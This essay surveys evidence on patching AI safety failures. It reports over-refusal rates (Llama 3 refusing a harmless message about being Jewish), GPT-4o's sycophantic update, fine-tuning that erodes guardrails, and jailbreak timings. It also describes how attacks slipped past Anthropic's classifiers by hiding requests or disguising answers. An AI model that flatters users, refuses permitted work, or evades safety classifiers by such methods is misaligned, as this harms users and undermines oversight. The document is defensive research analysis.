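Two older benchmarks made over-refusal easier to measure. XSTest pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look dangerous. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on both and also measured how often each model gave harmful answers.

The rate at which models wrongly refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to the rate at which they answered toxic prompts harmfully, with a correlation of −0.03. On OR-Bench, a small Llama 3 model wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and answered 0.3% of toxic ones harmfully. A small DeepSeek model refused only 0.3% of the harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 did well on both measures (0.8% and 0.2%), and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both (40.7% and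 11.7%). Some refusals were clearly reactions to a topic. Llama 3, for example, refused to respond to a message in which someone said they were proud to be Jewish.

These results are weak evidence that a developer can make a model safer without making it less helpful, because they compare different developers' models instead of showing what happens when one developer tightens one model. A skilled developer can do better than a careless one on both safety and helpfulness, which hides any trade-off that each of them faces. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found this pattern among 72 models. Across all of them, over-refusal had no significant relationship with harmful behaviour, but within families of models that rarely did anything harmful, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

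Tests of 2026 models on sensitive subjects also show a trade-off, among the safest systems, between handling harmful prompts well and answering harmless ones. In *BioTIER* (2026), a biology benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score on harmful prompts, 96.4%, but scored only 76.3% on harmless ones. Most of the other models that did well on harmful prompts answered over 85% of the harmless ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which covers national security and public safety, found no model that both scored below 15% on harmful compliance and refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests.

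A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is safe. *RefusalBench* (2026) scores models on biological research prompts with Youden's *J*, which is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model tested but had a *J* close to zero. Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

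In Anthropic's own tests, one newer model refused fewer harmless requests than an earlier model, while another refused more. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. But it responded safely to 97.8% of harmful requests, down from 99.3% for Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of questions about illegal drugs. In cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

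Some changes have improved both safety and helpfulness, or improved one without hurting the other. OpenAI's safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests both safer and more helpful, and Anthropic cut Fable 5's false positives without making attacks noticeably easier. In each case, the developer changed what it trained the system to do. Hurried patches usually make an existing safeguard stricter, which is more likely to reduce helpfulness.

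### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. One change added a training reward for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

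Changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way whenever a model's behaviour depends on a balance between competing scores. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main signal, and each of three new changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.6 less, but with all three it scores 0.2 more, so training favours flattery.

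OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and it released the model anyway. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

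These changes were product improvements rather than safety patches. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change had contributed. Still, the episode shows that testing changes one at a time is not enough, and that testing them together catches a problem only if someone has thought to measure it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release checks. It recovered quickly because it could restore the old model, but this also undid whatever the update had improved.

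### Later training can undo earlier safety training

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can remove its safeguards. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes an experiment with a Llama 2 chat model that at first scored zero on a measure of harmfulness. The researchers sorted a public set of instructions into groups by how similarly the model represented them. They fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from a group made up mostly of requests for lists. Its harmfulness score rose to 56%, compared with 75% after training on 100 deliberately harmful examples.

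They think the model adapted too closely to a narrow set of similar examples and lost part of its earlier training. In further experiments, they gave models different safety examples before fine-tuning them for another task. Attacks succeeded up to 10 percentage points more often when the safety examples resembled the later task. So a developer can't tell from a safety patch alone how durable it will be, because that also depends on what the model learns next.

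New versions of commercial models can also handle some subjects worse than earlier ones. Anthropic found some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected them by changing the system prompt for its Claude website. New models differ from old ones in many ways, so forgetting is only one possible cause.

### Thousands of edits to one model

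The longest records of repeated changes to a single model come from model editing, which corrects individual facts, such as which city a sports team plays in, by directly changing a small part of the model's weights. Researchers can make thousands of these edits automatically and check whether each one worked.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested two leading editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, on models with up to six billion parameters. ROME changes one layer of the network, and MEMIT spreads each change over several. At first nearly every ROME edit worked, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and its answers about related facts got worse. Then, after somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier ones, and it could no longer do simple language tasks or take new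 edits. With MEMIT, the sudden forgetting began after about 1,400 edits.

The two collapses had different causes. When the researchers applied the edit that had crippled a model under ROME to an unedited copy, it crippled that copy too, so the collapse did not come from accumulated damage. It looked that way because a long series of edits is more likely to include a bad one. These bad edits moved the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. The edit that crippled a model under MEMIT did not cripple an unedited copy, so MEMIT's collapse did depend on the edits that came before.

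Later work removed much of the problem. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) presents revised versions of ROME that preserved the model's other abilities through long series of edits. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that methods like these overtrained on each fact, and that the edited weights grew until their layers dominated the model's output. They stopped each edit earlier and limited that growth, and could then make 10,000 edits without lowering the model's scores on other tasks.

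The comparison in *MEMOIR (2025)* gives results for a Llama 3 model after 15,000 edits:

| Method | Edits recalled | Edits recalled when reworded | Unrelated facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| WISE | 43% | 41% | 100% |
| GRACE | 99% | 28% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 87% | 78% | 98% |

GRACE's corrections damaged nothing else, but most of them failed when the question was reworded, much as a fixed text pattern blocks only one wording of an attack. MEMOIR's corrections worked much better on reworded questions, and its recall had fallen only from 92% to 87% since the 7,000th edit.

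*UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable results through as many as two million edits, though its developers did not evaluate the edited model's wider performance at that scale. The method rescales each change using running statistics from the edits so far. To explain why this works, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *More Edits, More Stable* that rescaling, combined with a penalty on large changes, keeps each update limited in size and increasingly independent of earlier ones. Early edits could even help later ones succeed, the opposite of what happened in XCON. When they removed the rescaling, performance collapsed immediately.

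These successes may not carry over to harder material. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models (2026)* tested edits to models that handle both text and images. Every method got sharply worse within 50 edits, and two methods fell to nearly zero at 250 edits on both versions of one model. With some methods, the model forgot early edits but kept recent ones. With WISE, another method, early and recent edits did equally badly, which suggests that the accumulated edits were interfering with one another.

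The results on editing facts are weak evidence about how many safety patches a model can take, because safety patching is harder in some ways and easier in others. A fact has a definite right answer, and a good edit changes only that fact and what follows from it, whereas a safety patch has to cover many requests whose limits nobody can state exactly, while attackers look for the gaps. Edits about different people or places also have little to do with one another, but safety patches often push towards the same response, a refusal. That may help patches support each other, but it also lets over-refusal build up, as it did in the filter. A developer fine-tuning for safety can include old failures and harmless requests in the training, which the simplest editing methods do not do. The editing results do show that the outcome depends heavily on how the developer makes each change.

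### Whether each patch does more damage than the last

All these side effects could occur without a system becoming harder to patch. Suppose we measure damage as the share of harmless requests refused, or the share of old failures that have come back. If each patch adds the same amount of damage, the total rises in a straight line, which may still be serious. The comparison with rule bases holds only if later patches tend to do more damage than earlier ones.

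Arif and colleagues come closest to measuring this for safety patches in a language model, because they also tested Llama 2 after the second of its three patches. The first patch was meant to prevent toxic replies, and the table shows the share of provocative prompts that still drew one.

| How they added later patches | First patch alone | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the same prefix again | 43% | 58% | 85% |
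| Froze the old prefix and added another | 43% | 83% | 93% |

With a single prefix, the second patch undid 15 percentage points of the first patch's benefit and the third undid another 27. With separate prefixes, the second undid 40 points and the third another 10, partly because little of the benefit was left to lose. The third patch may have done more damage than the second in the single-prefix test because it taught a different kind of behaviour, targeting harmful requests rather than gender bias, and not because it came later. Reversing the order would help to separate the two explanations. Three patches to one small model are too few to establish a trend.

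Mixing old examples into the training for the second patch did not protect the first one. The toxic share was 58% with or without them. The old examples did keep the text more fluent and reduce bias further. So reusing old failures does not guarantee that a model won't forget earlier patches, at least when a patch is as small as a short prefix.

The best evidence on patching written instructions comes from spreadsheet tasks. In *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents studied their own successes and failures on these tasks and proposed patches to a set of instructions. When the team added the most useful patch at each step, scores rose for a few steps and then levelled off. Later patches fixed some tasks but broke others that had worked, and many repeated advice already in the instructions.

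In most of the team's comparisons, merging all the patches at once worked better than revising the instructions after each failure. On one test, a large Qwen model succeeded on 66% of tasks with instructions merged from its failures, 62% with instructions the agents revised after each failure, and 48% with the original human-written instructions. Like McDermott's rewrite of R1, the merge removed duplicates and resolved conflicts that piecemeal additions had left in place.

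Sangfor's safety classifier is the main evidence that damage from patches need not build up in a product. After five later patches, it performed almost as well on an early threat as it had before them. But Sangfor releases only versions that pass its tests on old threats, so patches cause damage more often than the released versions show. A classifier also has a much narrower job than a chatbot.

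No leading AI developer appears to have published a similar series for a general-purpose model. To produce one, a developer would need to rerun the same tests of harmless requests and old failures after every patch, including on versions it decided not to release. Anthropic's published comparisons of successive Claude models can't substitute for such a series, because too much else changes between models.

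## Whether patching or attacking becomes more expensive over time

A patch makes attacks harder only if it removes a noticeable share of the failures an attacker could exploit, so the effort an attack takes depends on how many distinct failures a system has. Nobody has counted them for a language model, but security experts have long argued about how many there are in ordinary software.

Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, explained that if vulnerabilities are sparse, each repair leaves attackers with noticeably fewer to find, but if they are plentiful, attackers and defenders mostly find different ones, so repairs barely slow attackers down. The security expert Dan Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy all those on the market and have them fixed. Schneier thought they were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than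 others. Heartbleed, for example, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further and argues that any modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities to find.

### The arithmetic of patching

Suppose a chatbot has a fixed number of failure types, all equally easy to find, and its developer makes 50 patches. The table compares patches that each stop one type with patches that also stop 5% of the remaining types.

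| Types at the start | Left if each patch stops one type | Left if each patch also stops 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 (50%) | None, after about 36 patches |
| 1,000,000 | 999,950 (99.995%) | About 77,000 (8%) |

With 100 types, even the narrow patches halve the problem. With a million, a developer making 50 narrow patches a year would need 10,000 years to halve it. The wider patches work in both cases, so the dispute over how many types each patch covers matters a great deal for how much work patching takes.

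An attacker needs only one gap, and 77,000 remain. But someone trying techniques at random would now need about 13 times as many attempts to find one.

This simplified model ignores that some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose 50 easy types account for 90% of successful attacks on the unpatched chatbot, and the other 999,950 types share the remaining 10%. Patching the easy types makes successful attacks ten times rarer, even though 99.995% of the types remain. After that, each narrow patch prevents only about one in ten million of the original successful attacks. A developer in this position would make rapid progress at first and then almost none, so good results in the first year of patching are weak evidence of good results in the fifth.

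### Whether repairs use up the flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla doubted that finding flaws did much good. He reasoned that if researchers were depleting a program's supply of flaws, they should find fewer as the program aged. In the simplest model he used, the discovery rate after time *t* is *Nbe*^(−*bt*), where *N* is the number of flaws at the start and *b* is how quickly people find them. He found no clear sign of such a decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0.

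If the rate at which people find flaws never falls, the supply of flaws is effectively unlimited. Repairs then cost money without making the attacker's next search any harder, and announcing a flaw tells attackers about it before everyone has installed the fix. Rescorla's data did not rule out a constant rate, but they were too noisy to show that the rate was constant.

Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that reports of old flaws had declined in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced each of 140 flaws back to the version that introduced it, and about 62% were already in the version released in May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two thirds of the flaws present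 at the start. Finding even the first half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years.

The other 38% of the flaws arrived with later code, so developers were adding new flaws while they fixed old ones. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

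The more often two people find the same flaw, the fewer flaws this suggests there are. If two testers each find 50 failures at random among 100, they should have about 25 in common. Among a million, they would almost certainly have none. The evidence from software is mixed. The security researcher Matt Blaze compared two studies, one in which other people had independently found 15–22% of the flaws and another in which the figure was under 6% a year. AI developers could estimate the number of failures by counting duplicates among the jailbreaks that separate teams report, though teams that start from the same well-known techniques would produce many duplicates even if failures were plentiful.

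Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people had looked for flaws, so they could not rule out that reports fell partly because researchers lost interest in old code. They suggested that the cost of finding a flaw might be a better measure than the number reported, and AI researchers have since begun to record something close to that cost.

### How long an expert takes to break in

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how long contractors took to write story passages in which someone got hurt but which its classifier failed to catch. After Redwood trained the classifier on such failures, the time needed to find a new one rose from 20 minutes to 44. When contractors had a software tool that helped them edit the passages, it rose from 13 minutes to 26. The training therefore roughly doubled the time attackers needed, but the tool cancelled much of the gain,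 because the 26 minutes needed with it against the improved classifier were only slightly longer than the 20 needed without it against the original. The classifier was small by today's standards and had one narrow job.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak for a commercial system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological weapons. The first system took ten minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known technique worked. The second required a new technique and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. AISI attributed the increase to faster repair of universal jailbreaks and extra layers of safeguards, including safety training and real-time monitoring, though it had still found a universal jailbreak in every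 system it had tested.

The newest figures are for cybersecurity. According to Digital Today, AISI took about six hours in 2026 to find a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request in the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the method also worked when the model was carrying out multi-step tasks. The security company Penligent reports that AISI then found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

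The six hours in 2026 can't be compared directly with the seven in 2025, because the subjects and systems were different. The testers also had help that a criminal would lack. In earlier joint work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitored requests, and switched off some protections so that testers could study the rest. An outsider would probably need longer. But many outsiders can try at once, and only one has to succeed and share the method for others to use it.

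How long a jailbreak lasts also affects how much work an attacker must do. If finding one takes an expert seven hours and the developer closes it a week later, the expert must spend about one working day a week to keep access. If finding one takes ten minutes, weekly patches barely slow the attacker. Seven hours is also little work for a government or a well-funded gang, particularly if the developer does not know the jailbreak exists and so never closes it.

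### The price of a safety classifier

Anthropic has published costs for successive versions of a safeguard that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the model's answer as it was generated, stopping it if it became harmful.

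Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, with classifiers trained to block help with chemical weapons, raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing than the model alone. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Neither system was shown both to withstand thousands of hours of human attacks and to add so few refusals.

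Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had found two kinds of attack that evaded the two-classifier design. One hid forbidden requests from the first classifier. The other disguised answers as harmless to the second classifier, which could not see the request. Anthropic's team responded by building a classifier that reads the request and answer together, which made disguises harder but raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

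The team then reduced the compute needed in two steps. First, a classifier that takes little compute screened every conversation and passed only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a better classifier. Then the team replaced the first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on signals the main model already produces while writing its answer, which takes almost no extra compute. The table counts attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

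| Version | Serious attacks per 100,000 test queries | Computing cost (two-classifier design = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 1.9 | 1 |
| One classifier that reads both | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Cheap screen, then a better classifier | 0.9 | about 0.28 |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | Lowest of the four | under 0.04 |

The last version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that did not block anyone. That is 500 per million requests, compared with the 3,800 extra refusals implied by the 2025 figure. Part of the reduction in computing came from newer, more efficient models rather than the design. The evidence on attacks is more limited than the evidence on computing and refusals. Testers found only two serious attacks on the second version and five on the third, so a couple more or fewer would change the rates a lot.

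The average times to find an attack are also not directly comparable across versions. On the oldest design, testers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours each. On the second, they found only one, which took 100 hours. On the third, serious attacks took an average of 33 hours, including attacks that answered only six or seven questions. In over 1,700 hours, nobody found a jailbreak of the final version that answered all eight in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts working outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks of the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

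Anthropic made its safeguard both cheaper and apparently stronger, the reverse of what happened to XCON, but it did so mainly by redesigning the safeguard. The old classifier checked only answers, so adding examples of disguised answers would not have given it access to the request that explained them. This supports the critics' claim that some failures need structural changes, and also shows that developers can make such changes without replacing the main model.

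### Automation on both sides

The original classifiers also needed much less expert labour than an expert system. As with Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic's staff wrote a constitution, and a language model used it to write example requests and answers, then translated and reworded them. In a step called automated red-teaming, another model used descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to write new attacks for the training data.

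This automation eases the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck that slowed expert systems, because people no longer have to write every case. Sangfor's AI agents similarly cut the human work for each new threat to about two hours. Labwizard's experts needed only 77 seconds per rule, but each rule covered a much narrower set of cases. Someone still has to notice when a constitution leaves out a dangerous subject or forbids a harmless one.

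Searching for jailbreaks can take a lot of computing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that one part of the company's automated red-teaming used 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, equal to one chip running for about 23 years. The estimate covers only the model under attack, not the attacking models. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI then patched those jailbreaks. Tests of older jailbreaks found no material regressions. Four outside companies also attacked the finished safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

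Without its outer safeguards, Astra refused 98.2% of jailbreak attempts in the most severe biological category, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In cybersecurity, the refusal rate rose from 59% to 91.5%. OpenAI had built the attacks to defeat its older models, so the comparison favours Astra. However, an attacking system that was not used in training Astra wrote half of the prompts, so the gains do not come only from memorising known attacks.

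Some of the improved protection also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, whereas Anthropic's classifiers had blocked fewer as they improved. SecureBio's questions were all about biology, so these results don't show how often Astra refuses ordinary requests.

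Attackers can automate too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's testers, after a model refused them, used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal substance. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Google's researchers had already found effective attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 for under $10 each. As models become cheaper and more capable, the hours an expert spends may become a poor measure of an attack's cost.

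Automation gives developers some advantages over outside attackers. A developer can let its attacking program read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' rules, while an outsider usually learns only whether a request worked. Thousands of failed attempts can also expose an attacker. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help and can restrict or ban them, so an outside attacker may need new accounts as well as computing power.

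### Whose costs have risen faster

In biology, the effort needed to attack has grown faster than the cost of defending, at least for the best-defended systems. The expert time an attack took rose about 40-fold between AISI's two tests, while Anthropic's classifier is now at least 26 times cheaper to run than the two-classifier design. These figures come from different tests, and developers also pay for researchers, prizes and red-teaming. They don't publish their total spending. That total has probably risen, but a large developer can spread it over hundreds of millions of users.

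The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in hours, whereas testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. The burden on defenders is also harder to limit, because a classifier often can't tell security staff from intruders, and blocking both drives away the staff.

Outside biological misuse, there is little sign that attacks take more effort than they used to. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of misuse. The latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. If anyone can download a model's weights, attackers can cheaply remove its safety training or switch off its filters, and the developer can't patch copies that people already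 have.

UK AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that safeguards depended mostly on how much effort companies had put into them. Companies have put far more of that effort into biology than into most subjects. Biology is also easier to defend, because relatively few people have a harmless reason to ask the most dangerous questions, so a developer can block a wide area around them. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology when it released Fable 5, but it could not have sold a model that did the same for programming or ordinary conversation.

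Software security has had the same imbalance. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argued that intensive study had made flaws sparse in a few important programs, such as the Chrome browser, while the world's other code was vast and gained new flaws faster than anyone could fix them. In AI safety, biological safeguards are like Chrome because testers have studied them intensively. Giving a model access to email, a web browser or a company's files adds targets that are closer to the other code, because attackers can start on them before testers have spent thousands of hours looking for flaws.
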